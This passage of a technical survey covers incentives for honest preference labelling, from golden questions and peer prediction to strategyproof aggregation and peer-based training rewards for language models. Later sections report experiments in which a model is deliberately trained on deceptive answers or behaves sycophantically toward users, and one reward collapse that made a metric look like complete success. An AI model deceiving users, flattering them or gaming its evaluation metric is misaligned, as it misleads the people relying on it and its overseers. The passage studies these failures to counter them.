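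This makes extra checks less useful than ordinary statistics would suggest. If effort were fixed above the pass mark, the chance of failing would shrink exponentially with the number of checks, n. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when annotators respond strategically, the company's shortfall under an all-or-nothing bonus shrinks only like 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checks to 400 reduces it by about 56%. For the same increase, their bound on the gap between actual and ideal effort shrinks by only about a third.

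Pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed does better than an all-or-nothing bonus. Its shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so using four times as many checks reduces it to 25%. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no payment rule has a faster rate. However, the all-or-nothing bonus gives the company clearer control over the minimum effort.

The quality of the checks matters as much as their number. Suppose that at η = 0.9, one more percentage point of attention costs the annotator 10 cents. The company then has to pay 22 cents for each percentage point of checks passed if c = 0.9, and 56 cents if c = 0.36. Over 50 checks, the standard deviation of the annotator's pay due to luck is $0.92 with c = 0.9 and $3.72 with c = 0.36. The weaker check would need about 16 times as many labels to reduce the risk to the same level.

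To use these formulas, the company must know how much money would compensate annotators for their effort. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, suggest learning the right bonus by trying several and watching how often annotators agree. If two equally accurate annotators make independent errors and agree on a share m of tasks, their accuracy is ½ + ½√(2m − 1), so an agreement rate of 68% implies an accuracy of 80%. Annotators who copied from a chatbot would also agree more often, and the company would mistake their copying for effort.

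### Choosing golden questions for preference data

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria from their model. Golden questions should have answers that nearly all attentive people agree on, because otherwise a wrong answer is weak evidence of low effort. They should also look like the ordinary questions, or annotators will make an effort only on the golden ones.

To find such questions in bulk, they run an existing reward model over the unlabeled pairs and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Among the tenth of pairs where the model was most certain, its choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets. (The labels in one of them, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4.) They suggest having experts review the candidates.

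The review is important because golden questions inherit the reward model's biases. If the model favours long answers, an annotator who always picks the longer response will pass. A collector can prevent this by ensuring that the shorter response is correct in about half of the golden questions.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their selection method on 90 annotators from Prolific, who chose the safer of two responses in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 annotators, the golden questions looked like ordinary pairs. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs.

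| Type of golden question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless annotators better, but the advantage was only 4.1 points, and with seven scored pairs per person, chance alone gives it a standard error of about 5 points. Everyone was eligible for the bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether the bonus made people more careful. The seven ordinary pairs also had clear answers, so the experiment doesn't establish how well golden questions predict care on difficult pairs.

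### Known answers and collusion

When a collector checks some labels against known answers, annotators who agree to lie risk losing pay. Gao and colleagues study a collector who compares a share p of the labels with evaluations from trusted people, such as teaching assistants in a course where students grade one another. The collector pays for the remaining labels either by peer prediction or with a fixed amount.

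In the following example, honest annotators are right 80% of the time and the trusted evaluations are always right. Everyone can also see a cue unrelated to quality, such as which response is longer. Both the checks and the peer payments use Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

| What all annotators do | Average pay for a checked label | Average pay from peers |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.30 | 0.18 |
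| Reverse every report | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| Follow the cue | 0 | 0.50 |

Any checking at all, even of one label in a hundred, breaks the tie between honesty and reversal.

Deterring annotators from following the shared cue takes much more checking. If careful judgment takes effort worth 0.03 points, an honest crowd earns more than one that follows the cue only when the collector checks over 56% of the labels. If the collector drops the peer payments and pays a fixed amount for unchecked labels, an honest annotator gains 0.30p points for effort worth 0.03, so checking just over 10% of the labels makes honesty each annotator's best choice whatever the others do.

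Gao and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", prove that this ordering holds for every peer-prediction rule they know of that needs no prior knowledge, with a mild condition on the rules that use forecasts. Peer payments reward annotators for agreeing with the group, so when the group follows a cue, the checks have to outweigh both that reward and the effort of evaluating carefully.

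The result changes if the collector requires only that honesty be one equilibrium among several. Peer payments in this example then need no checks, since 0.18 exceeds 0.03, while the fixed payment still needs a 10% check rate. Gao and colleagues also treat effort as all or nothing, and they ignore the cost of the payments, which is more reasonable for grades or points than for wages.

### What peer comparisons can still add

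*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion by changing these assumptions. In its model, annotators can choose any level of effort, pay cannot be negative, and the collector wants to spend as little as possible. The paper rates a peer-based score by the share of tasks a collector would have to check to motivate the same effort for the same money.

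They simulated 50 annotators who each labeled 50 tasks, with five annotators per task and error rates taken from a real crowdsourcing dataset. The collector ranked annotators by score and paid each one according to how many others they outscored. At a moderate level of effort, plain agreement and peer truth serum did better than checking 60% of the tasks. Correlated agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%. The determinant-based rule from the previous section performed poorly because its scores were very noisy.

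Xu and colleagues say that their findings refute, or at least qualify, the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. The findings qualify it for honest annotators who are tempted to be lazy. Their model assumes that everyone reports what they actually judged, which rules out the shared cue and collusion that drive Gao and colleagues' result. A collector worried about both laziness and coordination could use peer scores to measure effort in normal times and known answers to detect when annotators have switched to a shared cue.

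Expert time is another reason to keep some peer comparison. In *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017) show that if a supervisor checks annotators directly, the number of checks must grow in proportion to the crowd. They propose a hierarchy in which the supervisor checks the top layer, and each annotator below shares one task with someone in the layer above, whose answer serves as the check. If each person checks ten people in the layer below, the supervisor can oversee 1,110 annotators in three layers. Honest work is the only equilibrium, and the incentive doesn't weaken in lower layers, provided that annotators know their level in advance. The scheme needs tasks with objective answers, because otherwise each layer learns to match the taste of the one above.

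Collectors can also choose which labels to check. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2020) let the probability of a check depend on the reports and prove that their rule is optimal in a model with two possible grades.

### Recognizable questions and contested ones

Golden questions save expert time because many annotators can answer the same ones, but reuse makes them easier to identify. De Alfaro and colleagues point out that workers can find them by comparing task lists. Suppose each annotator receives the same 24 golden questions and 76 ordinary pairs drawn from a pool of 100,000. Two annotators who compare lists will find the 24 golden questions in common and almost never an ordinary pair. The problem is especially bad for preference data with one label per pair, because any pair two annotators have both seen must be a test.

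Drawing each person's 24 questions at random from a pool of 2,000 would reduce the average overlap between two people to about 0.3 questions. Checking a random sample of labels after annotators have submitted them prevents annotators from recognizing the checked questions, but requires new expert judgments each time.

Some collectors reveal golden questions so that annotators learn from the feedback. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that testing people both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality better than either alone, and that warnings and bonuses improved quality further. The workers did object-detection tasks, where they can see exactly what they missed.

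Golden questions need clear answers, so even secret ones only test attention on clear cases. An annotator who wants to steer the model can answer all the clear cases honestly, collect the bonus, and lie only on contested pairs, where there is no known answer to check against.

A collector could include contested pairs among the golden questions, but would then have to decide which answer is correct. A careful annotator who agrees with the collector on 70% of such pairs would fail a 24-question test of them 77% of the time if the pass mark were 19. It would therefore be sensible for the annotator to guess the collector's preferences instead of reporting their own. Repeating questions to check consistency doesn't require the collector to choose a correct answer, although removing people who fail the check can still change which response wins.

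## Annotators who want to change the model

Golden questions and peer payments have little effect on annotators who care more about the resulting model than about their pay. To deter them from lying, the developer has to combine the labels so that an annotator can never bring the model closer to what they want by giving a false label.

### Averages and medians

Suppose five annotators each have an ideal for how cautious a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideals are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The developer asks for these numbers and uses the average, which is 0.52 if everyone is honest. If nothing limits the reports, the last annotator can report 2.8 and move the average to exactly 0.9. If reports are capped at 1, the same annotator can raise the average only to 0.54. But the other annotators have the same incentive to exaggerate. Once they have all exaggerated as far as it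 helps them, their reports are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the developer can no longer tell an ideal of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

The median of the honest reports is 0.5, and it stays there whether the last annotator reports 0.9 or 2.8. A report below 0.5 could move it, but only further from 0.9. The median is therefore strategyproof for people who want the result as close as possible to their own ideal. It also resists collusion, as long as colluders don't pay one another. To raise the median above 0.5, at least one person whose ideal is 0.5 or less would have to report a higher number, and that person would be worse off. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how far the other ideals are from it. It would still be 0.5 if the two highest ideals were both 1.

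### Why pooled comparisons invite lying

Reward models learn from comparisons instead of numbers, but pooling comparisons creates a similar problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others:

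Borda count of a = average over the other responses b of P(a random annotator prefers a to b).

This happens because the best-fitting scores predict the same average win rate for each response as in the labels. A response's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the response with the highest average win rate also gets the highest score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, a separate score for each response, and a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. A neural reward model trained on one comparison per response meets these conditions only roughly.

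Under the Borda count, an annotator can help a favourite response by ranking its main rival below responses that are obviously worse. In the following example, five annotators each compare all six pairs of four responses. Three rank the responses a, b, c, d from best to worst, and two rank them b, a, c, d. One of those two then claims to prefer both c and d to a.

| Response | Wins with honest labels | Wins after the lie |
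|---|---|---|
| a | **13** | 11 |
| b | 12 | **12** |
| c | 5 | 6 |
| d | 0 | 1 |

Two false labels out of 30 change the winner from a to b, although three of the five annotators prefer a. The annotator honestly prefers b to a, so neither false label is on that pair. Golden questions could catch these lies because everyone else agrees that a is better than c and d. Such lies are harder to tell from honest judgments when the weaker responses are closer in quality to a.

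Annotators can have understandable reasons for trying to change the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. A low-income student who knew this could try to correct it by always ranking answers about grants first.

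Pooling is less open to manipulation if the model doesn't always give the top-scoring response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that chooses between two responses with probabilities set by its fitted scores, and is used on the same pairs it was trained on. If annotators' preferences are linear in known features of the responses, this model has the same average effect on each person as drawing a random annotator for every pair and following that person's choice. The two false labels would then only make the model choose c or d over a more often, which the liar doesn't want.

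The result requires labels without noise. If annotators normally choose the better response only 70% of the time, one of them can gain influence by choosing it every time. Following randomly chosen annotators can also be very bad for people on average, because it gives a slight preference as much weight as a strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in theory, though it was moderate in their four datasets of real preferences. Reinforcement learning usually pushes a model towards high-scoring responses, which brings it closer to the Borda case.

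### How much one annotator can change

Kleine Buening and colleagues study a setting in which k annotators each label n comparisons. Each annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's d known features, using that annotator's own weights. Honest annotators label according to the Bradley-Terry model with their true weights, and strategic ones label as if they had different weights. Each annotator wants the final model to earn a high reward under their true weights. The developer wants the highest average reward across annotators, which economists call social welfare.

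Estimating each annotator's weights and choosing the response with the highest total reward is not strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. One of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples shows this with two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Response a has 1/2 of each feature, while b has 3/4 of detail and no warmth. If both are honest, a wins by 1 to 3/4, and Ana gets 1/2. If Ana falsely reports a weight of −1 for warmth, she cancels Ben's weight. Response b then wins by 3/4 to 1/2, so Ana gets 3/4 and Ben gets nothing.

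A lie can do much more damage if it concerns a feature nobody cares about. Suppose that response a is worth 1 to nine annotators and 0 to Ana, while b is worth 0 to the nine and 1 to Ana. Response b also uses bullet points, to which everyone is indifferent. The honest totals are 9 for a and 1 for b. If Ana chooses the response with bullet points in every comparison, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices will greatly overestimate how much she values them. Once that estimate exceeds 8 points, b wins, and the true average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for an existing method of this type, a single strategic annotator can reduce social welfare from near its maximum to almost zero in the worst case.

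### Why full protection costs so much

No method can avoid this problem for all possible preferences without a large loss of welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this by turning any learning method into a voting rule. They represent each voter as an annotator with matching rewards, run the method, and treat the response it favours as the winner. If the method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter, a "dictator", or always choose between the same two options.

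Both kinds of rule can produce very bad results. For example, ten annotators might each have a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, while all ten value a compromise response at 0.99. The compromise gives an average reward of 0.99, but a dictator would choose their own favourite, which gives an average of 0.1. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help, because any of the ten would do the same. A rule that only chooses between two fixed responses fails when both are worth almost nothing to everyone.

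With k annotators and rewards between 0 and 1, any strategyproof method can therefore fall short of the best average reward by at least (k − 1)/k. It cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is about 2.5% for a team of about 40, like InstructGPT's. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the limit holds even if the developer knows every reported preference exactly.

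This limit is a worst case over all possible preferences, and real annotators may agree much more than the ten in the example. It doesn't apply to the five annotators who reported how cautious a model should be, because each wants a result close to their own point on a single scale. When preferences have a structure like this, a method can protect against strategic annotators without giving up too much.

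### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies the median to feature weights. (An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's labels most probable.) It has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's labels alone.
2. Work out which other weights are still plausible given those labels.
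3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, and repeat this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

In the bullet-point example, nine of the ten annotators give bullet points no weight, so the median weight is zero whatever Ana's labels suggest.

The method's guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that rewards are linear in known features. This rules out, for example, an annotator who likes detail only when it is accurate, unless the developer has included accurate detail as a separate feature. The features are also fixed in advance, whereas reward models normally learn them during training.

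The second assumption is that the average feature values a policy can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. This means the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the weight is negative. Ana's reported weight for warmth can affect only warmth, so she has no reason to misreport it.

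Without the box, more of one feature can mean less of another, and annotators can again gain by lying. Suppose the policy must choose between the earlier responses, a (1/2 detail, 1/2 warmth) and b (3/4 detail, no warmth).

| Annotator | Weight for detail | Weight for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 0.8 |

Under the median weights, a wins 0.9 to 0.75. Ana prefers b, which is worth 1.5 to her, compared with 1.4 for a. If she claims not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth falls to 0 and b wins 0.75 to 0.5.

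The box condition is hard to meet for language models. A response can hardly be both as short and as complete as possible, or refuse a request while giving all the help the user asked for. A developer could look for features that vary more independently, but annotators' preferences might not be linear in those features.

Even when both assumptions hold, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can change the median. The most an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to κ√(d/n), where κ is large if the annotator's comparisons say little about some of the policies the developer could choose. If everyone is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

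√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. With 10 features and 40 annotators, the first term is 0.5. For the second term to be as small, each annotator would have to label 64,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of annotators halves the first term, but each of them then has to label 64 times as many comparisons to halve the second. These are upper bounds and may be far too cautious, but they suggest that the method suits a few annotators with many labels each better than a large crowd.

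The first term also relies on the median weight being close to the average weight. If six annotators slightly prefer warm responses and four strongly dislike them, the median favours warm responses even though the average would count against them. Training separate reward models for different groups would avoid some of these conflicts, but there would no longer be one model for everyone.

### Paying for agreement, charging for influence

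Paying for agreement with peers gives annotators who want to change the model only a weak reason to be honest, because the penalty for a false label doesn't depend on how much the label changes the model. In the earlier bonus-penalty example, a false label earns 0.48 points less than an honest one, or about 20 cents at 42 cents per point. A company that wanted the model to favour its product could submit 1,000 false labels for about $200 in lost pay.

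The collector could make each point worth more money, but this soon becomes impractical. Deterring someone who values a false label at $5 takes more than $10 per point, and an honest annotator's pay would then vary by over $13 per comparison through luck alone. Even then, annotators who coordinate their false labels may lose nothing.

A charge based on an annotator's influence is a better fit. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory. Annotators report how strongly they favour each answer, as probabilities, and the developer chooses the result with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each annotator then pays for the harm their report does to the others:

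charge = (others' total distance from the chosen result) − (others' total distance from the result that suits them best).

The five ideals for how cautious the model should be illustrate this. With squared distance as the measure, the result is the average, which was easy to manipulate without a charge. The table shows the outcome for the annotator whose ideal is 0.9.

| Report | Result | Squared distance from 0.9 | Charge | Total cost |
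|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.04 | **0.18** |
| 2.8 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An annotator does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. This is because minimising one's own distance plus the charge is the same as minimising everyone's total distance, which the rule already does when reports are honest.

The charge has to match how much annotators care about the result. If the last annotator cares ten times as much as the formula assumes, they do best by reporting about 2.1 and paying to move the result to 0.76. Influence charges are also open to collusion, unlike the median. Suppose the annotator at 0.6 also wanted 0.9. Honest reports would give a result of 0.58, at a total cost of 0.128 to each of the two. If they agree to report 1.22 each, the result rises to 0.71 and each one's total cost falls to 0.102, because each false report makes the other's influence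 look less harmful.

Charging people whom the developer normally pays is awkward too. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or a company could build it into personalised payments. Charges are more natural when the participants are customers. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups, such as a company's departments, that share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. Without charges, a group can usually gain by understating the value of the responses it likes least, which makes the final model produce more of the ones it prefers. With VCG-style charges, a group does best by reporting honestly, and honesty remains close to the best choice when the reports contain errors.

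Both methods ask participants for more than comparisons. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, calculate the payments from pairwise comparisons instead. With K comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks like 1/√K, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The result is about allocating resources, with electricity customers as the example, and assumes each person's costs are linear in known features.

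### Giving more weight to accurate annotators

Influence itself can serve as the reward. In Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, annotators report the probability that one response is better, and the developer later observes which response customers prefer. After each round, the developer updates every annotator's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error), where α sets the speed of adjustment.

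Under squared error, annotators do best by reporting what they believe, as with the scoring-rule payments. An annotator who believes the probability is 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. With α = 0.1, an annotator who reports honestly for fifty rounds ends up with about 1.6 times the weight they would have had by exaggerating. Hao and Duan prove that the method's total error over T rounds exceeds that of the best single annotator by an amount that grows only like √T, so the average excess per round goes to zero, which it does not do with equal weights. They tested the method on simulated annotators.

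The proof assumes that annotators want as much weight as possible and don't care which way the model moves. An annotator with a particular goal could earn weight by answering routine questions honestly, then use that weight to give their lies more influence on the few questions that matter. The method also requires observing customers' actual preferences, so it measures accuracy by what the majority of them prefer.

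Whether a rule is strategyproof depends on what people want from it. The median worked for the five annotators because each wanted a result close to their own ideal. Hao and Duan find that it fails in their setting, where each annotator wants the developer to select their own report as the median, so the annotators converge on a common number whatever they believe.

### Steering a model with honest labels

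A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent manipulation by the person who decides which annotators judge which responses. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) tested whether someone who knows annotators' past judgments could steer a model through task assignment. Every annotator kept the same workload, every item received the same number of judgments, and all the judgments were honest.

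In one split of a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, the share of items that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 15.64% to 72.37%. In another split, it rose from 0% to 5.02%. In a test with more annotators and items, the estimated rise was about 6 percentage points, and the uncertainty range included zero. All these experiments selected from judgments that people had already given, and nobody has yet shown the effect in a live labeling project.

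A second task used ratings of hazards in road videos. Models steered towards higher and lower ratings differed by an average of 7.04 points on a 100-point scale. The gap fell to 2.76 points when a rule that ignored past judgments fixed half of the assignments in advance, without reducing anyone's workload. With a different type of model, the gap fell from 9.00 to 3.47 points. Fixing how many items of each kind a person judges also narrowed the gap for videos, but not for chatbot conversations.

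Demographic quotas don't prevent this kind of steering, since it worked in the chatbot experiments even though they preserved the mix of annotators for every item. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record how the collector assigned tasks and what information the collector had at the time, as well as how many people took part.

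## Peer scores as a training reward for language models

In the methods described so far, people submit reports, and a score determines their pay or their influence. Researchers have begun to apply similar scores to answers written by language models and to use the scores as the training reward, in place of human labels or a learned reward model.

### What changes when models are the respondents

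Much of the theory also applies to language models because it concerns patterns in the reports, not who submits them. A score computed only from the reports still can't distinguish an honest group from one that reverses every answer, and models that base their reports on a shared cue can still score higher than models that do the task honestly.

Points in a training run are free, whereas BTS for human annotators could cost several dollars per pair. A developer can also sample dozens of answers and forecasts from a model for one question.

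The theory also assumes that respondents choose the strategy that earns them the highest reward. Training only makes high-scoring answers a little more likely, starting from the model's current behavior, so it could settle at a truthful equilibrium or somewhere else. The respondents may also be copies of one model, whose mistakes are much less independent than those of separately recruited people. For these reasons, success with models is weak evidence that the same scores would make human annotators more honest.

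### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use three roles. The source is the model under evaluation, the target is another model that answers the same question, and the expert is a third model that predicts the target's answer. The source's score is

log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t),

where A_s and A_t are the source's and target's answers and the expert supplies both probabilities. The score is positive if reading the source's answer makes the target's answer easier to predict. The second term doesn't depend on the source, so the incentives are the same as under Miller and colleagues' logarithmic rule. The difference is that the collector no longer has to know the probabilities.

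The method works on free text. The expert sees three earlier questions with both models' answers, then the new question with the source's answer. The software measures the probability that the expert assigns to the exact text of the target's answer, then measures it again with the source's answers removed. If the log-probability is −280 with them and −300 without them, the source earns 20 points. The idea is that a model that solves a hard problem can often help the expert anticipate other models' mistakes, while a model that fails does little to help the expert predict a correct solution.

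Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more, if all participants and experts share a common prior. Models trained on different data may not. A second theorem therefore allows different priors, provided that they are independent draws from one population and do not differ too much. The number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

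(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

I₀ limits how strongly two answers can be related, L₀ limits how much priors can disagree about an answer, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than ε by being the only one to lie.

With four possible answers, I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. A version mentioned in the proof has ε² in place of ε and would require even more. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the support for the method comes from the experimental results rather than the formula.

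### Retraining a deceptive model

In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original Llama answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer for DPO and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, giving 120,000 pairs.

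This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. It also worked better than training on ratings from a model judge that grades each answer from 1 to 10, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But three of the four copies were honest, so the task was mainly to identify the one that differed from the others.

How peer prediction compares with a judge depends on how much larger the answering models are. When they were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, the judge's ratings identified deceptive answers less well than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a small expert can't answer the question itself and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more and loses more points.

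Larger experts can make peer prediction worse. The next table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct, for answering models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | **0.19** | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
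| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | **0.24** |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. But the expert's size doesn't fully explain this. In a test that paired an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, a 7-billion-parameter expert favoured the honest version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 81% of questions, as often as the best small expert did with any model. To choose a good expert, a developer would need some questions with known answers, which Qiu and colleagues also recommend.

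The method can fail when many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, but results were mixed with three.

### Bayesian truth serum within one model

Mytsyk and colleagues use BTS to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's stated view instead of the answer it would otherwise give. The model receives a true-or-false question along with a user's claim, such as that Erdenet is the capital of Mongolia. It produces 64 responses, each with an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would say "true". BTS scores each response against the others, so forecasts about people are scored against the model's own answers.

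The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes responses more likely if they score above their group's average and less likely if they score below it. Since BTS scores add up to zero, that average is zero, and the sign of a response's score determines whether it becomes more or less likely.

Training SmolLM3-3B with the BTS reward reduced the share of answers it changed under user pressure from 23% to 4%. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 93% under pressure but fell from 97% to 95% without it. Only one of four other models clearly improved on these questions, although all five models held their positions longer in a separate test with repeated pushback. Ordinary training on labeled examples reduced the share of changed answers to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation, so the BTS reward makes most sense where labels are scarce.

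Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group with accurate forecasts, following the user earns less than answering honestly, on average over questions. "Honestly" here means giving an answer drawn from the model's own beliefs, whether or not they are true. Following the user can still earn more in some cases. For example, if 90% of responses already agree with the user while everyone forecasts 50%, always following the user earns an information score of 0.59 and honest answering earns 0.37.

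### Which part of the reward does the work

The following changes, in percentage points, are for SmolLM3-3B on 100 test questions, when the prompt asked only for an answer.

| Training reward | Answers that flip under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full BTS | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Forecast score only | −14 | +11 |
| Known correct answers | −18 | +17 |
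| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust BTS | +11 | −13 |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

Each reward had only one training run, and the changes have a standard error of at least about 5 points from chance alone. The differences between the successful rewards are therefore too small to rank them.

The forecast score's success is puzzling because a response's own answer affects the score only through its small effect on the group's shares. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested explanations. The prompt's statement that surprisingly common answers earn rewards may discourage the model from following the user. Responses that give the majority answer may also contain better forecasts, so rewarding good forecasts would indirectly reward that answer.

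The results for Robust BTS are surprising too, because its guarantee of honesty holds even in small groups. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that BTS and Peer Truth Serum work because they give higher scores for rarer answers, while Robust BTS rewards matching a peer. They also mention noise as a possible cause, since each Robust BTS score depends on only two peers.

Training with Robust BTS may mostly follow noise when its scores barely separate the answers. If all responses forecast a share y for an answer and the actual share is p, Robust BTS scores that answer 4δ(p − y) higher than the other on average, where δ is the smaller of y and 1 − y. Like BTS, it therefore favours the surprisingly common answer, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose 80% of the 64 responses say "true" and all of them forecast 90%. BTS gives "false" an information score 0.81 higher than "true". Under Robust BTS,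 the advantage is only 0.04, about half the standard error of that difference across the whole group.

### When answers collapse before forecasts catch up

BTS works as intended only if forecasts change along with the answers. In one training group, 62 of the 64 responses were "false", one was "true" and one was unreadable. Two of the "false" responses forecast that 57% and 60% of people would say "true". If those forecasts were typical, "false" was far more common than expected and had an information score of about 0.85, while the one "true" response had about −3.6. In that case, the reward pushes the model further towards the answer it already gives almost every time.

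Once every response gives the same answer and forecasts it with certainty, all scores are zero and training no longer changes the model. The model collapsed to this state when trained with the information score alone, because nothing kept its forecasts accurate. When the prompt also asked for a forecast, its accuracy was 49% with or without user pressure.

Its measured flip rate under that prompt was zero because it always gave the same answer. Flip rate was the measure used to select the final model, so the collapse looked like a complete success. The full BTS reward led to a similar collapse in Phi-3, another of the five models, and Mytsyk and colleagues had to use the correct answers to pick an earlier version.

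### What unlimited rewards could achieve

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask what peer scores could achieve in principle if the developer loses nothing by giving rewards and can make them as large as it likes. An agent's type consists of its unknown goals and abilities and its private information. Each agent reports its type, and the developer then prescribes an action.

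The first part of the reward is a constant Λ times a score for the beliefs about other agents that the reported type implies. The second part cancels whatever an agent of the reported type would gain or lose from the prescribed action. Any other action carries an infinite penalty. If Λ is large enough, it is an equilibrium for agents to report their types honestly and take the prescribed actions, for any behavior they are capable of.

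In the paper's example, each of two agents has type H or L. An H agent believes the other is H with probability 2/3, and an L agent is certain the other is H. Under a quadratic score, an H agent expects 5/9 if it tells the truth and 1/3 if it lies, while an L agent expects 1 if it tells the truth and 7/9 if it lies. Lying therefore lowers either type's expected score by 2/9, and the developer can multiply that loss until it outweighs any other motive. With human annotators, the payments needed to do this soon became impractical.

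This adds goals and actions to Qiu and colleagues' account of truthful answers and doesn't require the agents to share a prior. But the developer has to know what each type believes about the others, which Qiu and colleagues leave to the expert model. Bergemann and colleagues call the result a benchmark. It also doesn't rule out other, dishonest equilibria. Current training methods may not let the developer set rewards as freely, either. GRPO, for example, divides each score by the spread of scores in its group, so multiplying all the scores by ten has no effect.

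### Agreement among copies

None of these theorems implies that a model's beliefs are true. If copies of a model learned the same misconception, they will agree on it when they report honestly, and the score can't distinguish that agreement from agreement on a fact.

Suppose several copies of a model have learned the same answers to many two-choice questions, and 80% of those answers are right. Each copy gives the learned answer 95% of the time and departs from it independently of the other copies, so it is right on 77% of questions. A separately trained model is right on 90%, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If the target is a copy and the expert knows these rates, another copy scores 0.38 on average under Qiu and colleagues' method, while the more accurate model scores 0.10. Training on that score would favour the copies' answers, including their shared mistakes.

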